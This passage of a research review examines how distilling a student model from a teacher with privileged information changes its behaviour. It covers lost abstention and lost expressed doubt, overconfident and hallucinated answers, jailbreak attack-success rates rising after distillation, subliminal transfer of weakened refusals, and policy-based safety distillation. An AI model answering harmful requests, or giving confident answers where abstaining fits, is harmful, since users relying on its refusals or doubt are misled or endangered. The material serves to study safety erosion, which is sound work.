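The students could still zoom but no longer did so reliably. When forced to use the tool, they chose a region containing the evidence about 75% of the time, as often as the original model. When zooming was optional, they did it on only 9% to 67% of the questions they would get wrong without it.

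Dai and colleagues also trained their own students, using a frozen copy of the original model as the teacher. With a plain crop teacher, zooming fell to 48% and abstention fell by 15.5 points. A second version of the teacher exaggerated the difference the crop made to its predictions. Training with this version gave higher accuracy, but zooming fell to 13% and abstention fell by 34.5 points. The crop was the teacher's main advantage, so it is the most likely cause of these changes.

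#### Rewarding the student for looking

LEAP keeps this second form of distillation for the answer and adds separate training for the decision to zoom and the choice of region:

1. **When to look:** The student answers each training question several times without zooming. Training then makes it more likely to zoom on questions it often gets wrong than on those it usually gets right.
2. **Where to look:** The student proposes a region and earns a reward for its overlap with the teacher's crop. The overlap is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. A region of the right size but shifted sideways by half its width would score one third.
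3. **What to answer:** The student learns from the teacher's probabilities, as before.

The student zoomed on most questions only when both additions were used. With distillation only, it zoomed on 13% of questions. Adding only the reward for the region raised this to 33%, adding only the training on when to look lowered it to 2%, and adding both raised it to 87%. On ZoomBench, a test of small visual details, the student trained with the full method scored 69.6% when it chose the regions itself and 69.5% when the researchers supplied the correct region.

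Rewarding correct answers instead of overlap worked less well, because the student could still see the whole image and sometimes answered correctly after zooming in on the wrong place. Among correct answers that used a zoom, the zoom missed the evidence 54% of the time under the correct-answer reward, compared with 18% under the overlap reward.

LEAP barely changed how often the student abstained when it couldn't see the evidence. The abstention rate was 39.5% with distillation alone and 38.5% with the full method, far below the original 74%. This is unsurprising, because LEAP rewards looking but doesn't reward abstaining when looking fails. LEAP also depends on the teacher's extra information being available in the student's own image, since zooming in can't reveal, for example, a child hidden behind a truck.

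### Language models that stop expressing doubt

A language model working through a mathematics problem checks its work in writing. It may write "wait" or "maybe", reconsider a step and try another approach. A teacher with the solution in its prompt has little need for this checking.

*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measured how a 7-billion-parameter model's answers changed as the model received more help. The paper counted ten words that often signal doubt, including "wait", "perhaps" and "check", in answers to 100 problems that the model solved only some of the time.

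| Help in the prompt | Average score | Average length in tokens | Doubt words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Solution without its reasoning | 0.78 | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| An answer the model had written with the full solution | 0.95 | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| Full solution with its reasoning | 0.98 | 1,873 | 8.8 |

Shorter answers account for much of the fall in doubt words, but the rate also fell, from about 14 per thousand tokens when the model had no help to fewer than five when it had the full solution.

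The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers it had written with the full solution. Its accuracy fell from 54.8% to 20.2% on AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, and from 92.2% to 65.5% on MATH500, an easier test. Fine-tuning the model on its own work doesn't explain these drops, because training on 800 correct answers it had written without help left accuracy at 51.0% and 90.9%.

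The answers written with help were also about a sixth as long, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of doubt from that of length. In a more direct test, Kim and colleagues trained the model by reinforcement learning and penalised the ten doubt words. Performance fell, though less than under self-distillation. These answers also became shorter, but the penalty applied only to the doubt words.

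Training a model not to express doubt can do similar damage even without privileged information. In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) instructed models to solve problems without expressing uncertainty, then fine-tuned each model on 800 of its own correct answers. On AIME 2024, a 32-billion-parameter model's score fell from 80.0% to 43.3%, or from 24 problems to 13. Four smaller models also did worse, some by only two problems.

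They also tried adding doubt by cutting off failed attempts partway through, inserting a sentence such as "Wait, is that correct?", and letting the model continue. The model then reached the right answer in around 15% of cases. Some attempts recovered without the inserted sentence, but it helped more when the cut came later. Near the end of an attempt, almost none recovered without it.

#### Familiar and unfamiliar problems

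Self-distillation doesn't always make a model worse. Kim and colleagues cite earlier results in chemistry, physics, biology, materials science, tool use and programming, where the same method produced more accurate and much shorter answers than reinforcement learning. They attribute the mixed results to how closely the test problems resemble the training problems.

A student that has practised a type of question many times may have little to gain from stopping to check. The chemistry data has 2,400 questions but only six main types. The programming benchmark has 131 problems, and the researchers who used it trained and tested on the same ones. The mathematics training data has about 14,000 distinct problems, and the tests use different ones.

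To test this explanation, Kim and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on sets of 1 to 512 mathematics problems. With 128 or fewer problems, self-distillation quickly raised the training score and made answers up to eight times shorter. With 512, it scored lower than reinforcement learning even on the training problems. On unfamiliar tests, the self-distilled models did worst when trained on the fewest problems, and even those trained on the full set scored lower than the original model.

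When the teacher had the full solution, self-distillation lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy by about 40% on AIME 2024 and 15% on AMC 2023, another competition. Accuracy fell less when the researchers removed the reasoning from the teacher's copy of the solution, and more when they updated the teacher during training, because each more confident student then helped produce a more confident teacher.

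### Accuracy and safety

Most of these mathematics results measure a loss of accuracy. Losing expressed doubt becomes a safety problem when someone relies on the model to indicate that it may be wrong. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs k and abstaining is worth nothing. Answering is then worthwhile only if the probability p of being right satisfies

p > k / (1 + k)

If the penalty for a wrong answer is nine times the reward for a correct one, the model should answer only when it is at least 90% likely to be right. A teacher with the solution is almost always above this threshold. Its student may often be below it, but the imitation loss doesn't include the penalty, so copying the teacher doesn't train the student to abstain.

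The abstention test by Dai and colleagues measures this kind of loss directly. Of 200 questions for which the evidence in the image was masked, the original model answered 52 and abstained on the rest. The student trained with OPD-Aha answered 143, nearly three times as many. Students also falsely reported objects in images more often, a form of hallucination, though the increase was smaller in larger models. On one benchmark, these false reports rose by 8 to 14 percentage points in the 4-billion-parameter students and by 1 to 11 points in the 9-billion-parameter ones.

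The evidence from mathematics is less direct. Kim and colleagues' counts include the reasoning before the final answer, so they don't show whether the answer itself conveyed the right amount of confidence. A calibration test would check, for example, whether answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Kim and colleagues warn that training that suppresses doubt may produce confident wrong answers. Dai and colleagues cite *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026), which links this kind of distillation to overconfidence in language models.

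Expressed doubt can also be a poor warning of error. In their work on strategic information allocation, Kim and colleagues examined cases in which a reasoning model questioned an earlier step without any visible error. On average across four models, only about 24% of these doubts arose when the reasoning had gone wrong, so a user who treated each one as a sign of error would usually be mistaken. The doubts still help the model find mistakes, so losing them clearly harms accuracy on hard problems. How much the loss harms someone deciding whether to trust an answer depends on how well the remaining doubts match real errors.

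### What the teacher's solution contributes

He, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* that a teacher with a solution teaches the student little and mainly controls how long the student reasons. Moving the student's probabilities towards the teacher's shortens the student's reasoning, and moving them away lengthens it.

They first trained three models with the ordinary forward KL, keeping the models' explicit reasoning mode switched off throughout. All three moved closer to their teachers, wrote shorter answers and generally became less accurate. On AIME 2024, the 1.7-billion-parameter model fell from 14.8% to about 9.4%. The researchers then reversed the direction of training by replacing the teacher's probabilities with the target

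target(a) ∝ p(a)² / q(a)

where p is the student's probability for token a and q is the teacher's. Suppose the student gives "wait" a probability of 10% and the teacher gives it 3.5%. If every other token changes in equal proportion, the target is about 25%, so training makes the student more likely to reconsider.

With a gentler version of this reversal, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 27.1% to 73.8%. *Overcoming Scaling Limits* reports 75.1% for the same model before any training, apparently with its reasoning mode switched on, so the reversal may have recovered an ability the model already had. Under the stronger reversal, answers grew until all of them hit the maximum length unfinished, and accuracy fell to zero.

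The most surprising result was that moving away from the teacher still raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score to 71.5% when the teacher was given a solution to a different problem. When both kinds of solution noticeably changed a token's probability, they changed it in the same direction more than 91% of the time. Both made words such as "maybe", "wait" and "check" less likely.

Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, reach a milder version of this conclusion by comparing students whose teachers did and did not have a reference. The teacher used its reasoning mode, while the student answered directly during training and used its reasoning mode in the tests. Distillation without a reference raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 1.8 percentage points. The gain was 1.7 points when the teacher was given a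 wrong answer taken from another problem, and 3.1 points when it was given a polished solution. The extra gain from the polished solution was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the six kinds of reference tested.

The benefit was clearer in a second model family. Halfway through training, distillation with a complete reasoning trace scored 2.0 points higher than distillation without a reference, but by the end every version of this student had fallen below the original model.

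The solution's content does help the teacher. In *Overcoming Scaling Limits*, the correct solution raised the 1.7-billion-parameter model's rate of recovery from failed attempts from 37% to 77%. The rate was 61% with the final answer alone and 32% with an unrelated solution. These figures are compatible with the dissenting view, because a teacher can use a solution to finish a problem without the student learning how to do so.

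Both dissenting papers dispute where gains in ability come from, but they still find that a reference solution makes doubt words less likely. If irrelevant solutions have this effect too, making the hidden information less revealing may not prevent it. A worked solution in the prompt may make the teacher write more confidently whatever the solution contains, and the student can copy that manner.

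He and colleagues also tested a separate, stronger teacher with and without the correct solution, keeping everything else the same. When the teacher had the solution, the student scored slightly lower, averaging 51.2% across seven benchmarks instead of 53.6%, and its answers were shorter throughout training.

It is less certain that losing the doubt words causes the loss of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues found that references made these words less likely both in a setup that improved the student and in one that harmed it. When they relaxed the training loss on these words, the student used them about as often as before. Developers therefore can't count on restoring a student's habit of checking by exempting "wait" and "but" from distillation.

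## Refusals that weaken when a language model copies another's outputs

A student can also become less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when its training data consists largely of refusals. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, trained three chat models to copy the responses of o1-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons privately before it answers. They hoped this would make the students refuse more reliably in many languages, but in their main runs all three answered more harmful requests than before.

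### Training on a safer model's refusals

The teacher was safer than any of the students, with an attack success rate of 3.1%. The researchers collected its responses to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages and trained each student to reproduce them. They then tested the students on 3,150 harmful prompts, also in ten languages, only four of which had appeared in training. Another model, GPT-4o, judged the answers. In a check of 300 answers, it marked 150 as unsafe, while people marked 136.

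| Student | Attack success before training | After copying all responses | After copying only plain refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |

The rises persisted across repeated training runs with different random seeds, averaging 19.7% for Gemma and 8.6% for Qwen. Llama's rise could be due to chance. Llama did give fewer safe answers, but mostly because more of its responses were garbled or irrelevant.

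Attack success also rose in larger models, by 8.4 percentage points in a 13-billion-parameter Llama model and 6.8 points in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, so small size doesn't explain the damage. It rose by less than one point in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The main runs trained only a small set of added parameters, but training all of Gemma-2-2B's parameters gave a similar result, 19.8%.

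Some of the rise in unsafe answers may reflect better language skills. Before training, 87% of Qwen's responses in Swahili were unusable. Training reduced that share by about ten percentage points, and the share of unsafe answers rose by a similar amount. A model needs to write coherent Swahili to give a harmful answer in it, so Qwen's low initial rate of unsafe answers did not show that it was refusing.

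#### Why plain refusals worked better

A model classed 57% of o1-mini's responses as plain refusals and 33% as "boundary" responses, which discuss a sensitive topic without giving harmful help. For example, o1-mini might explain a controversial historical event or steer a role-play away from danger. Removing the boundary responses lowered attack success in all three students, and two of them became safer than they had been at the start.

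Policy averaging is one possible explanation. The teacher may use its private reasoning to decide which requests it can safely discuss. A student that can't make this distinction would learn a mixture of refusing and discussing. Boundary responses made up 37% of the two groups combined, so a student that learned only the proportions would start discussing more than a third of harmful requests. It might also lack the teacher's skill at keeping the discussion harmless.

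That explanation doesn't cover Gemma. The success rate of attacks on Gemma more than doubled even when it copied only plain refusals. If every response in the training data is a refusal, their average is also a refusal, whatever hidden reasoning produced them. The training must therefore have weakened Gemma's refusals in some other way, unless the automatic sorting left many boundary responses in the data.

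Zhang, Liu and colleagues consider the most important cause to be catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier abilities when it trains on a narrow new task. Their results support this view, since training on plain refusals lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 4 to 9 percentage points, although the training data was unrelated to mathematics.

The comparison between the two datasets has two weaknesses. Plain refusals made up little more than half of the original data, so the students trained only on them may have been damaged less partly because they saw fewer examples. Training students on a random sample of the same size would test this. The researchers also tested the students' mathematics but did not measure how often they refused harmless requests, which a model trained only on refusals may start to do.

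### Training on harmless answers

Budathoki and colleagues trained three students on about 11,400 instructions from Dolly, all of them harmless, and gave the teachers no privileged information. Half of the loss measured how far the student's probabilities were from the teacher's, and the other half measured how well the student predicted Dolly's human-written answers.

The researchers compared two ways of formatting the same data. The chat format surrounds each message with special markers that separate the user's turn from the model's, while the plain format omits them. The researchers also fine-tuned each student on the human-written answers without a teacher. The table gives attack success rates on two sets of harmful prompts. Every model received these prompts in chat format.

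| Student | Test | Original | Fine-tuned, chat format | Distilled, chat format | Distilled, plain format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 53.2% | 51.4% | 19.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | HarmBench | 11.6% | 13.3% | 19.6% | 14.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 41.7% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | HarmBench | 17.7% | 31.9% | 30.8% | 17.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 28.7% | 30.9% | 27.4% |
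| Llama-3.2-3B | HarmBench | 12.2% | 22.5% | 39.8% | 29.8% |

In chat format, ordinary fine-tuning weakened refusals about as much as distillation did for Gemma on SORRY-Bench and for Qwen on both tests. Missing information can't explain this, because fine-tuning involved no teacher. It suggests that the students' earlier safety training eroded. The main exception is Llama on HarmBench, where distillation raised attack success much more than fine-tuning did.

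The paper also gives results for two other tests, AdvBench and JailbreakBench, but some of the fine-tuning figures appear to be fractions printed as percentages. For example, it lists the chat-format Llama model at 0.07% on JailbreakBench, down from 7.25%, when the true figure is probably 7%. The corrected figures are close to the distillation results, while the printed ones would mean that fine-tuning almost eliminated harmful answers.

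#### The effect of the chat format

Budathoki and colleagues also gave the teacher and student different formats. Their results show that the damage depends on the combination of the two formats, although they conclude that the student's format causes most of it.

| Teacher's format | Student's format | Gemma on SORRY-Bench | Llama on HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No distillation | No distillation | 16.0% | 12.2% |
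| Plain | Plain | 19.2% | 29.8% |
| Chat | Plain | 16.9% | 11.4% |
| Plain | Chat | 18.3% | 13.4% |
| Chat | Chat | 51.4% | 39.8% |

Attack success against Gemma rose by 2 points when only the student used the chat format, and by 35 points when both teacher and student used it. On HarmBench, Llama's refusals also weakened more when both models used a plain format than when their formats differed.

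The result for a plain-format teacher and a chat-format student is puzzling because half of the loss still came from human-written answers in chat format, and fine-tuning on those answers alone had raised Gemma's attack success to 53.2%. The teacher's probabilities may have protected the student's refusals in this case by keeping the student closer to its original behaviour.

The teachers could also have contributed to the weaker refusals. The paper describes them as standard chat models, but one set of results labels them as fine-tuned, and their instruction-following scores are closer to those of models trained on Dolly. In a separate test, fine-tuning a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model in chat format raised the success rate of attacks against it on SORRY-Bench from 12.1% to 46.4%. If the Gemma student learned from a teacher weakened in this way, it may have copied the teacher's weak refusals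 as well as losing its own.

#### What changed inside the students

The researchers also measured how strongly each model's activations separated harmful prompts from harmless ones along a "refusal direction", a pattern of activation associated with refusing. Chat-format distillation cut this separation by more than half in Gemma, while plain-format distillation cut it by 4%.

In a small test with 40 harmful prompts, adding the original model's refusal direction back into the activations of the plain-format students reduced attack success from 15% to 5% in Llama, from 7.5% to zero in Gemma and from 12.5% to zero in Qwen. This gave the students no new information about the requests, so the result fits the view that they still had the relevant information but had lost a response to it. The evidence is weak, however, because strengthening a refusal signal could make any model refuse more, including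 when it shouldn't.

### A medical student with few refusals to lose

Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, trained Llama-3-8B, a general model, on 25,000 answers that Meditron-7B, a medical model, had given to harmless questions. They tested Meditron, the original Llama and the trained student on 50 harmful medical requests they had written and 5,000 that a language model had generated.

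| Model | Unsafe answers to 50 written requests | Refusals of the same 50 | Unsafe answers to 5,000 generated requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, Meditron-7B | 33 | 43 | 48.9% |
| Llama-3-8B before training | 23 | 11 | 47.7% |
| Student | 43 | 3 | 65.3% |

The distilled student gave more unsafe answers than either its teacher or the model it started from. Jahan and Sun conclude that distillation reliably transfers medical skill but not safety.

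The figures for the teacher are hard to reconcile. If it refused 43 of 50 requests and gave 33 unsafe answers, at least 26 responses must have been counted as both. The researchers may have counted warnings as refusals even when harmful information followed, or the automatic classifier may have marked some harmless refusals as unsafe. In either case, a teacher with a 66% rate of unsafe answers is a poor example of a safe model.

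The starting model refused only 11 of the requests, so training could not remove many refusals. The model may have given fewer unsafe answers before training because it was worse at answering medical questions, in which case training made it more capable of giving harmful help. The training data contained no harmful requests, so the training loss did not depend on how the student responded to them.

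More training data came with more unsafe answers, which is consistent with this explanation. A student trained on about 1,000 answers from one medical dataset gave 34 unsafe answers to the 50 requests, and a student trained on more than 20,000 answers from another dataset gave 42. But the datasets also differed in content, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

It is also unclear how well the student copied its teacher. In one comparison on harmless questions, the student's answers were less similar in meaning to the teacher's than the untrained model's were. The experiment shows that training on harmless answers can make a student less safe, but it is weak evidence about whether a close copy of a safe model would also become less safe.

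### Students of DeepSeek-R1

The most widely tested students of this kind are six models that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek trained them on about 800,000 samples generated by R1, a 671-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before answering. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) explains that R1 also went through reinforcement learning with a safety reward model, which DeepSeek trained on 106,000 labelled prompts. DeepSeek documented no such safety training for the students.

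*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 open models from 13 families. The models distilled from R1 were one of the three most vulnerable families and consistently did worse than the models they were based on.

The largest student is the best one for studying erosion because its starting model, Llama 3.3 70B, already had safety training. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares this student with its starting model and its teacher. The table gives the percentage of safe responses.

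| Test | Llama 3.3 before distillation | Student | Teacher, DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests of many kinds | 52.9% | 46.0% | 51.6% |
| Help with cyberattacks | 27.1% | 22.3% | 7.4% |
| Misuse of a code interpreter | 70.4% | 43.2% | 49.6% |
| Phishing conversations | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The student and its teacher, R1, were both less safe than the student's starting model, Llama 3.3, on all four tests, so the student could have lost safety just by copying R1 accurately. This could explain the drop on the cyberattack test, where the student scored between R1 and Llama. But on the first and third tests the student was less safe than R1 too, so accurate copying can't be the whole explanation. Zhou and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning damaged Llama's existing safety training.

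The student fully refused 4.4% of 250 harmless requests, compared with 2.4% before distillation, so it hadn't become more willing to answer requests in general, although the difference is only five requests.

#### Mixed results in Chinese

*Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) found a less consistent pattern on a Chinese safety benchmark. It compared all six students with chat models of the same families and sizes. Accuracy at recognising risky content fell in four students and rose in two. The largest fall was from 91.6% to 81.9%, in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

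When the researchers asked risky questions that a model should refuse, four of the six students refused less often than before, by at most 5 percentage points. But the share of harmful answers also fell in four of the six, and in the smallest it fell from 15.8% to 7.1%. It rose only in the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, which had given no harmful answers before and then gave them about 1% of the time.

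The students were still less safe than their teacher. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) reports that R1 refused 67.6% of these questions and gave no harmful answers. The students refused 55% to 63% of them and gave harmful answers to between 0.9% and 7.1%.

Some of the before-and-after comparisons may use the wrong starting model. Zhang, Lei and colleagues compared the 7- and 8-billion-parameter students with chat versions of Qwen2.5-Math and Llama 3.1, but *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* lists the starting models as Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, apparently the versions without chat training. If so, these two students never had the chat models' refusals and couldn't have lost them in distillation.

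#### Other distilled models

Distillation doesn't always leave a model with weak refusals. Qwen3-8B, one of the three models that o1-mini's responses made less safe, was already distilled, yet its attack success rate at the start of that experiment was only 5.7%. According to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, its developer had trained it on the outputs of a much larger Qwen model and skipped the reinforcement learning that the larger model received.

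The distillation method can also matter. *aiXamine* (2026) compares two models distilled from Qwen2.5-14B. The one trained on R1's outputs became much less robust to adversarial inputs, while the one trained with another developer's method became more robust. The R1 student's internal activations had almost nothing in common with the original model's, while the other student's remained similar. The adversarial inputs were not requests for harmful help, so the result doesn't directly concern refusals, but it resembles Budathoki and colleagues' finding that students kept more of their refusals when training changed their activations less.

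### Hidden reasoning and filters

A commercial model's visible response may depend on reasoning the developer hides or on filters outside the model. Both are privileged information if the student can't observe them, but they don't necessarily create a harmful imitation gap.

Suppose a teacher receives a request x, writes hidden reasoning r and then gives an answer y. By policy averaging, the best student's probability for each answer is

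π_avg(y | x) = Σ_r P(r | x) · π_T(y | x, r)

This is also the overall probability that the teacher gives answer y to request x. A student that imitates the teacher perfectly therefore refuses each request as often as the teacher does, for example 97 times out of 100.

The clinician's note in the earlier dose example had a different effect because it contained a fact about the user that was not in the question. Hidden reasoning contains only what the teacher worked out from the request and its existing knowledge. Like a reference solution, it can still create a gap between teacher and student if the student is too weak to reach the same conclusion, though a student that reasons before answering might close that gap.

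Filters on a teacher's outputs affect the student mainly by changing its training data. Suppose the teacher would answer 30 of 100 harmful requests, and a filter blocks 27 of those answers. If the service replaces each blocked answer with a refusal message, the training data contains 97 refusals and three harmful answers. If the student's developer instead discards the blocked exchanges, 70 refusals and the same three harmful answers remain, so the share of harmful answers rises only from 3% to about 4%.

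The effect is larger if the filter blocks harmful requests before they reach the model and the developer discards them all, because the student then has no examples of refusal, as in the medical experiment. A filter could also use information that isn't in the request, such as the user's past activity, and the student would then have the same difficulty as with the clinician's note.

#### Evidence on hidden reasoning

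*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) studies students trained on their teachers' safety reasoning as well as their answers. A safety gap remained between teachers and students, and it was not proportional to the teacher's ability. This suggests that hiding the teacher's reasoning from the student is not the main cause of weak refusals.

The study traces many of the students' unsafe answers to tendencies of the models they started from. Sampling several answers and rejecting those that resembled the starting model's behaviour made the students safer on three benchmarks. The students could therefore already produce safer answers than they usually gave.

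*To Distill or Not to Distill: Knowledge Transfer Undermines Safety of LLMs*, as summarised by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, reports that several forms of distillation weakened safety, and that copying the teacher's full probabilities did about 50% more damage than copying its text. The paper attributes the extra damage partly to students becoming less certain about individual tokens in safety tests. The result suggests that a more detailed training signal can do more damage, but it doesn't rule out hidden reasoning as a cause, because the probabilities still don't reveal the teacher's reasoning.

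#### Developers' statements about copied safeguards

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies of training models on Claude's outputs without permission, and argues that the resulting models are "unlikely to retain" the original models' safeguards. Anthropic reports no safety tests of the copied models, and it has a commercial interest in discouraging the practice.

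The prediction is plausible for the data Anthropic describes, because the companies mainly sought examples of reasoning, coding and tool use, which would contain few refusals. The refusals of a student trained on them would come mostly from its starting model and any safety training its developer added. Anthropic notes that AI companies routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise distinguishes authorised from adversarial distillation. A company distilling its own model can include refusals in the data and give the student further safety training.

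### Teachers whose own refusals are weak

A student can become less safe by copying an unsafe teacher's harmless answers. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) tested this with two chat models in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*. For each model, they created a teacher by altering the model's internal activations to weaken its refusals. They then collected the teacher's answers to up to 1,000 harmless prompts and trained an unaltered copy of the model on them. They also trained a control student on the unaltered model's answers to the same prompts. The table shows attack success rates on 100 harmful prompts.

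| State of the teacher | Llama-2 teacher | Llama-2 student | Qwen2.5 teacher | Qwen2.5 student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact (control) | 1% | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| Slightly weakened | 14% | 1% | 23% | 12% |
| Moderately weakened | 45% | 5% | 59% | 25% |
| Strongly weakened | 94% | 25% | 83% | 41% |
| Most weakened | 97% | 33% | 92% | 60% |

Students trained on the most weakened teachers' answers complied with 33% and 60% of harmful requests. Control students, trained on an intact teacher's answers, hardly changed, so further training alone does not explain the difference. Since the training prompts were all harmless, the students must have picked up the change from the way the teacher answered ordinary questions, an effect researchers call subliminal learning.

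König and colleagues define the transfer ratio as the student's rise in attack success, compared with the control student, divided by the teacher's rise:

τ = (student's rate − control student's rate) / (weakened teacher's rate − intact teacher's rate)

The ratio is (60 − 6) / (92 − 4), or 0.61, for the most weakened Qwen teacher and 0.32 for Llama. Llama's students stayed safe until the teacher's refusals had almost disappeared, whereas Qwen's gradually became less safe.

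These results have three limitations. The researchers did not disturb the activations in a random direction as a control, so they can't show that the students responded specifically to the loss of refusals. In the safety test, about a fifth of the most weakened Llama teacher's responses were incoherent. Each student was a copy of its teacher, so the effect may be smaller between different models.

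The copied weights may also explain why the control students changed so little. If a model trains on answers sampled from itself, the expected change in its parameters is zero at the start, because

Σ_y π(y | x) · ∇ log π(y | x) = ∇ Σ_y π(y | x) = ∇ 1 = 0

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the parameters. König and colleagues always recorded the teacher's most likely next token instead of sampling, so the result applies only approximately. A different model's answers, or human-written ones, usually pull the parameters further from where they began. This could help explain why Dolly's human-written answers did much more damage than the intact teachers' answers did here.

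Subliminal learning can also affect agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) tested students trained on data from which researchers had removed the teacher's unsafe behaviour. In an environment where the tools actually ran, these students behaved unsafely 20 percentage points more often than a control group trained on data in the same format. Their general ability hardly changed, so ordinary performance tests would not have revealed the problem. The size of the effect varied widely between training runs.

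### Separating missing information from erosion

Erosion explains more of these results than missing information does. Fine-tuning without a teacher weakened refusals in Budathoki and colleagues' student models, and Gemma became less safe even when its training data consisted of o1-mini's plain refusals. But neither experiment included the control described earlier, in which the same teacher lacks its privileged information, so hidden reasoning could still have contributed to the losses in the o1-mini experiment.

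An experiment to separate the two causes would need a teacher whose reasoning the researchers could switch on and off. They would train four copies of one student on the same mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, using different responses:

- the teacher's answers after hidden reasoning
- the same teacher's answers without reasoning
- the teacher's reasoning together with its answers
- the student's own original answers

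Missing information would be the likely cause if the student of the reasoning teacher lost more refusals than the student of the non-reasoning teacher, and if showing the student the reasoning prevented the extra loss. The student trained on its own answers would show how much of the loss came from further training alone.

The researchers would have to match the amount and format of the training data, because Budathoki and colleagues found that formatting can have a large effect. The share of refusals would also have to match. A teacher that reasons may refuse more often than one that doesn't, and its student might then become safer just because it had more refusals to copy.

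Testing the students on both their training prompts and new ones would also help explain why their refusals weakened. A student that lacks necessary information can't match its teacher even on the training prompts. A student whose earlier safety training has eroded may copy the teacher's refusals on those prompts but answer other harmful requests. Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested their students on a different collection of prompts, mostly in other languages, so we can't tell from their results which explanation is right.

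Researchers would need about 1,800 harmful prompts per student to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in attack success from 10% to 13% at the usual 5% significance threshold. They would also need to repeat the training several times, since results can vary considerably between runs.

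## Refusals taught from a rulebook the student never sees

Developers also deliberately use privileged information to make a student safer. They put a written safety policy in the teacher's prompt, leave it out of the student's, and train the student to respond as the teacher does. Most of these methods are forms of self-distillation.

### From example conversations to written policies

Askell and colleagues introduced this technique, called context distillation, in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). Their teacher's prompt began with fourteen example conversations in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. On many evaluations, though not all, the student did about as well without these examples as a model that still had them in its prompt. None of the conversations showed the assistant declining a harmful request, yet the prompt improved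 results on tests of avoiding harm.

Meta used the technique to improve safety. *Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta placed an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before each prompt, collected the model's safer responses, and fine-tuned the model on them without the instruction. Meta used scores from a separate safety model to decide whether to apply the technique to each example. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) points out that Meta still used a safety prompt in all the evaluations in its report, so those results don't show how safe the student was without one.

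Deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues at OpenAI described in December 2024, removes a written safety specification from the student's input. The teacher has the specification in its prompt and reasons about how it applies to a request before answering. The student learns to reproduce the reasoning and the answer from the request alone. Because the reasoning often refers to the rules, the student learns to recall them as it reasons.

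### How PolicyAlign trains a student

Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyAlign*, distil a policy adapted from risk guidance by NIST, the US standards agency. It covers weapons, violence, privacy, computer security and other risks. The method has five steps:

1. **Write the requests.** A strong language model receives the policy and writes requests that would violate it.
2. **Filter them.** The model answers each request once with the policy and once without it. The researchers keep the requests for which the policy makes the most difference.
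3. **Let the student answer.** The student responds to each remaining request without the policy, in up to 512 tokens.
4. **Score the answer.** The teacher, which has the policy, assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens at every position in the student's answer.
5. **Update the student.** Training reduces the reverse KL between the student's probabilities and the teacher's.

The filter in step 2 uses the score

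s(x) = ℓ(student's answer) − ℓ(teacher's answer)

where x is the request and ℓ is the average log-probability per token that the student assigns to an answer. If the student's own answer averages −0.5 and the teacher's averages −1.7, the score is 1.2. The student would then readily give its usual answer and would be unlikely to write the one that follows the policy. When the student already refuses a request, the two answers are similar and the score is near zero. Compared with a random selection of the same size, filtering lowered attack success against a 7-billion-parameter model from 25.9% to 12.4% on WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests.

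The teacher changes slowly during training, because its weights are a moving average of the student's. With a decay of 0.99 per step, the original model still accounts for about 60% of the teacher's weights after the 50 training steps.

The table gives the average attack success rate over four sets of harmful requests and the share of harmless XSTest requests that each model fully answered. These XSTest requests only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process.

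| Model | Measure | Original | Policy in the prompt | Fine-tuned on safe answers | PolicyAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Attack success | 19.3% | 8.2% | 5.6% | 4.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Harmless requests answered | 92.0% | 68.8% | 73.2% | 90.0% |
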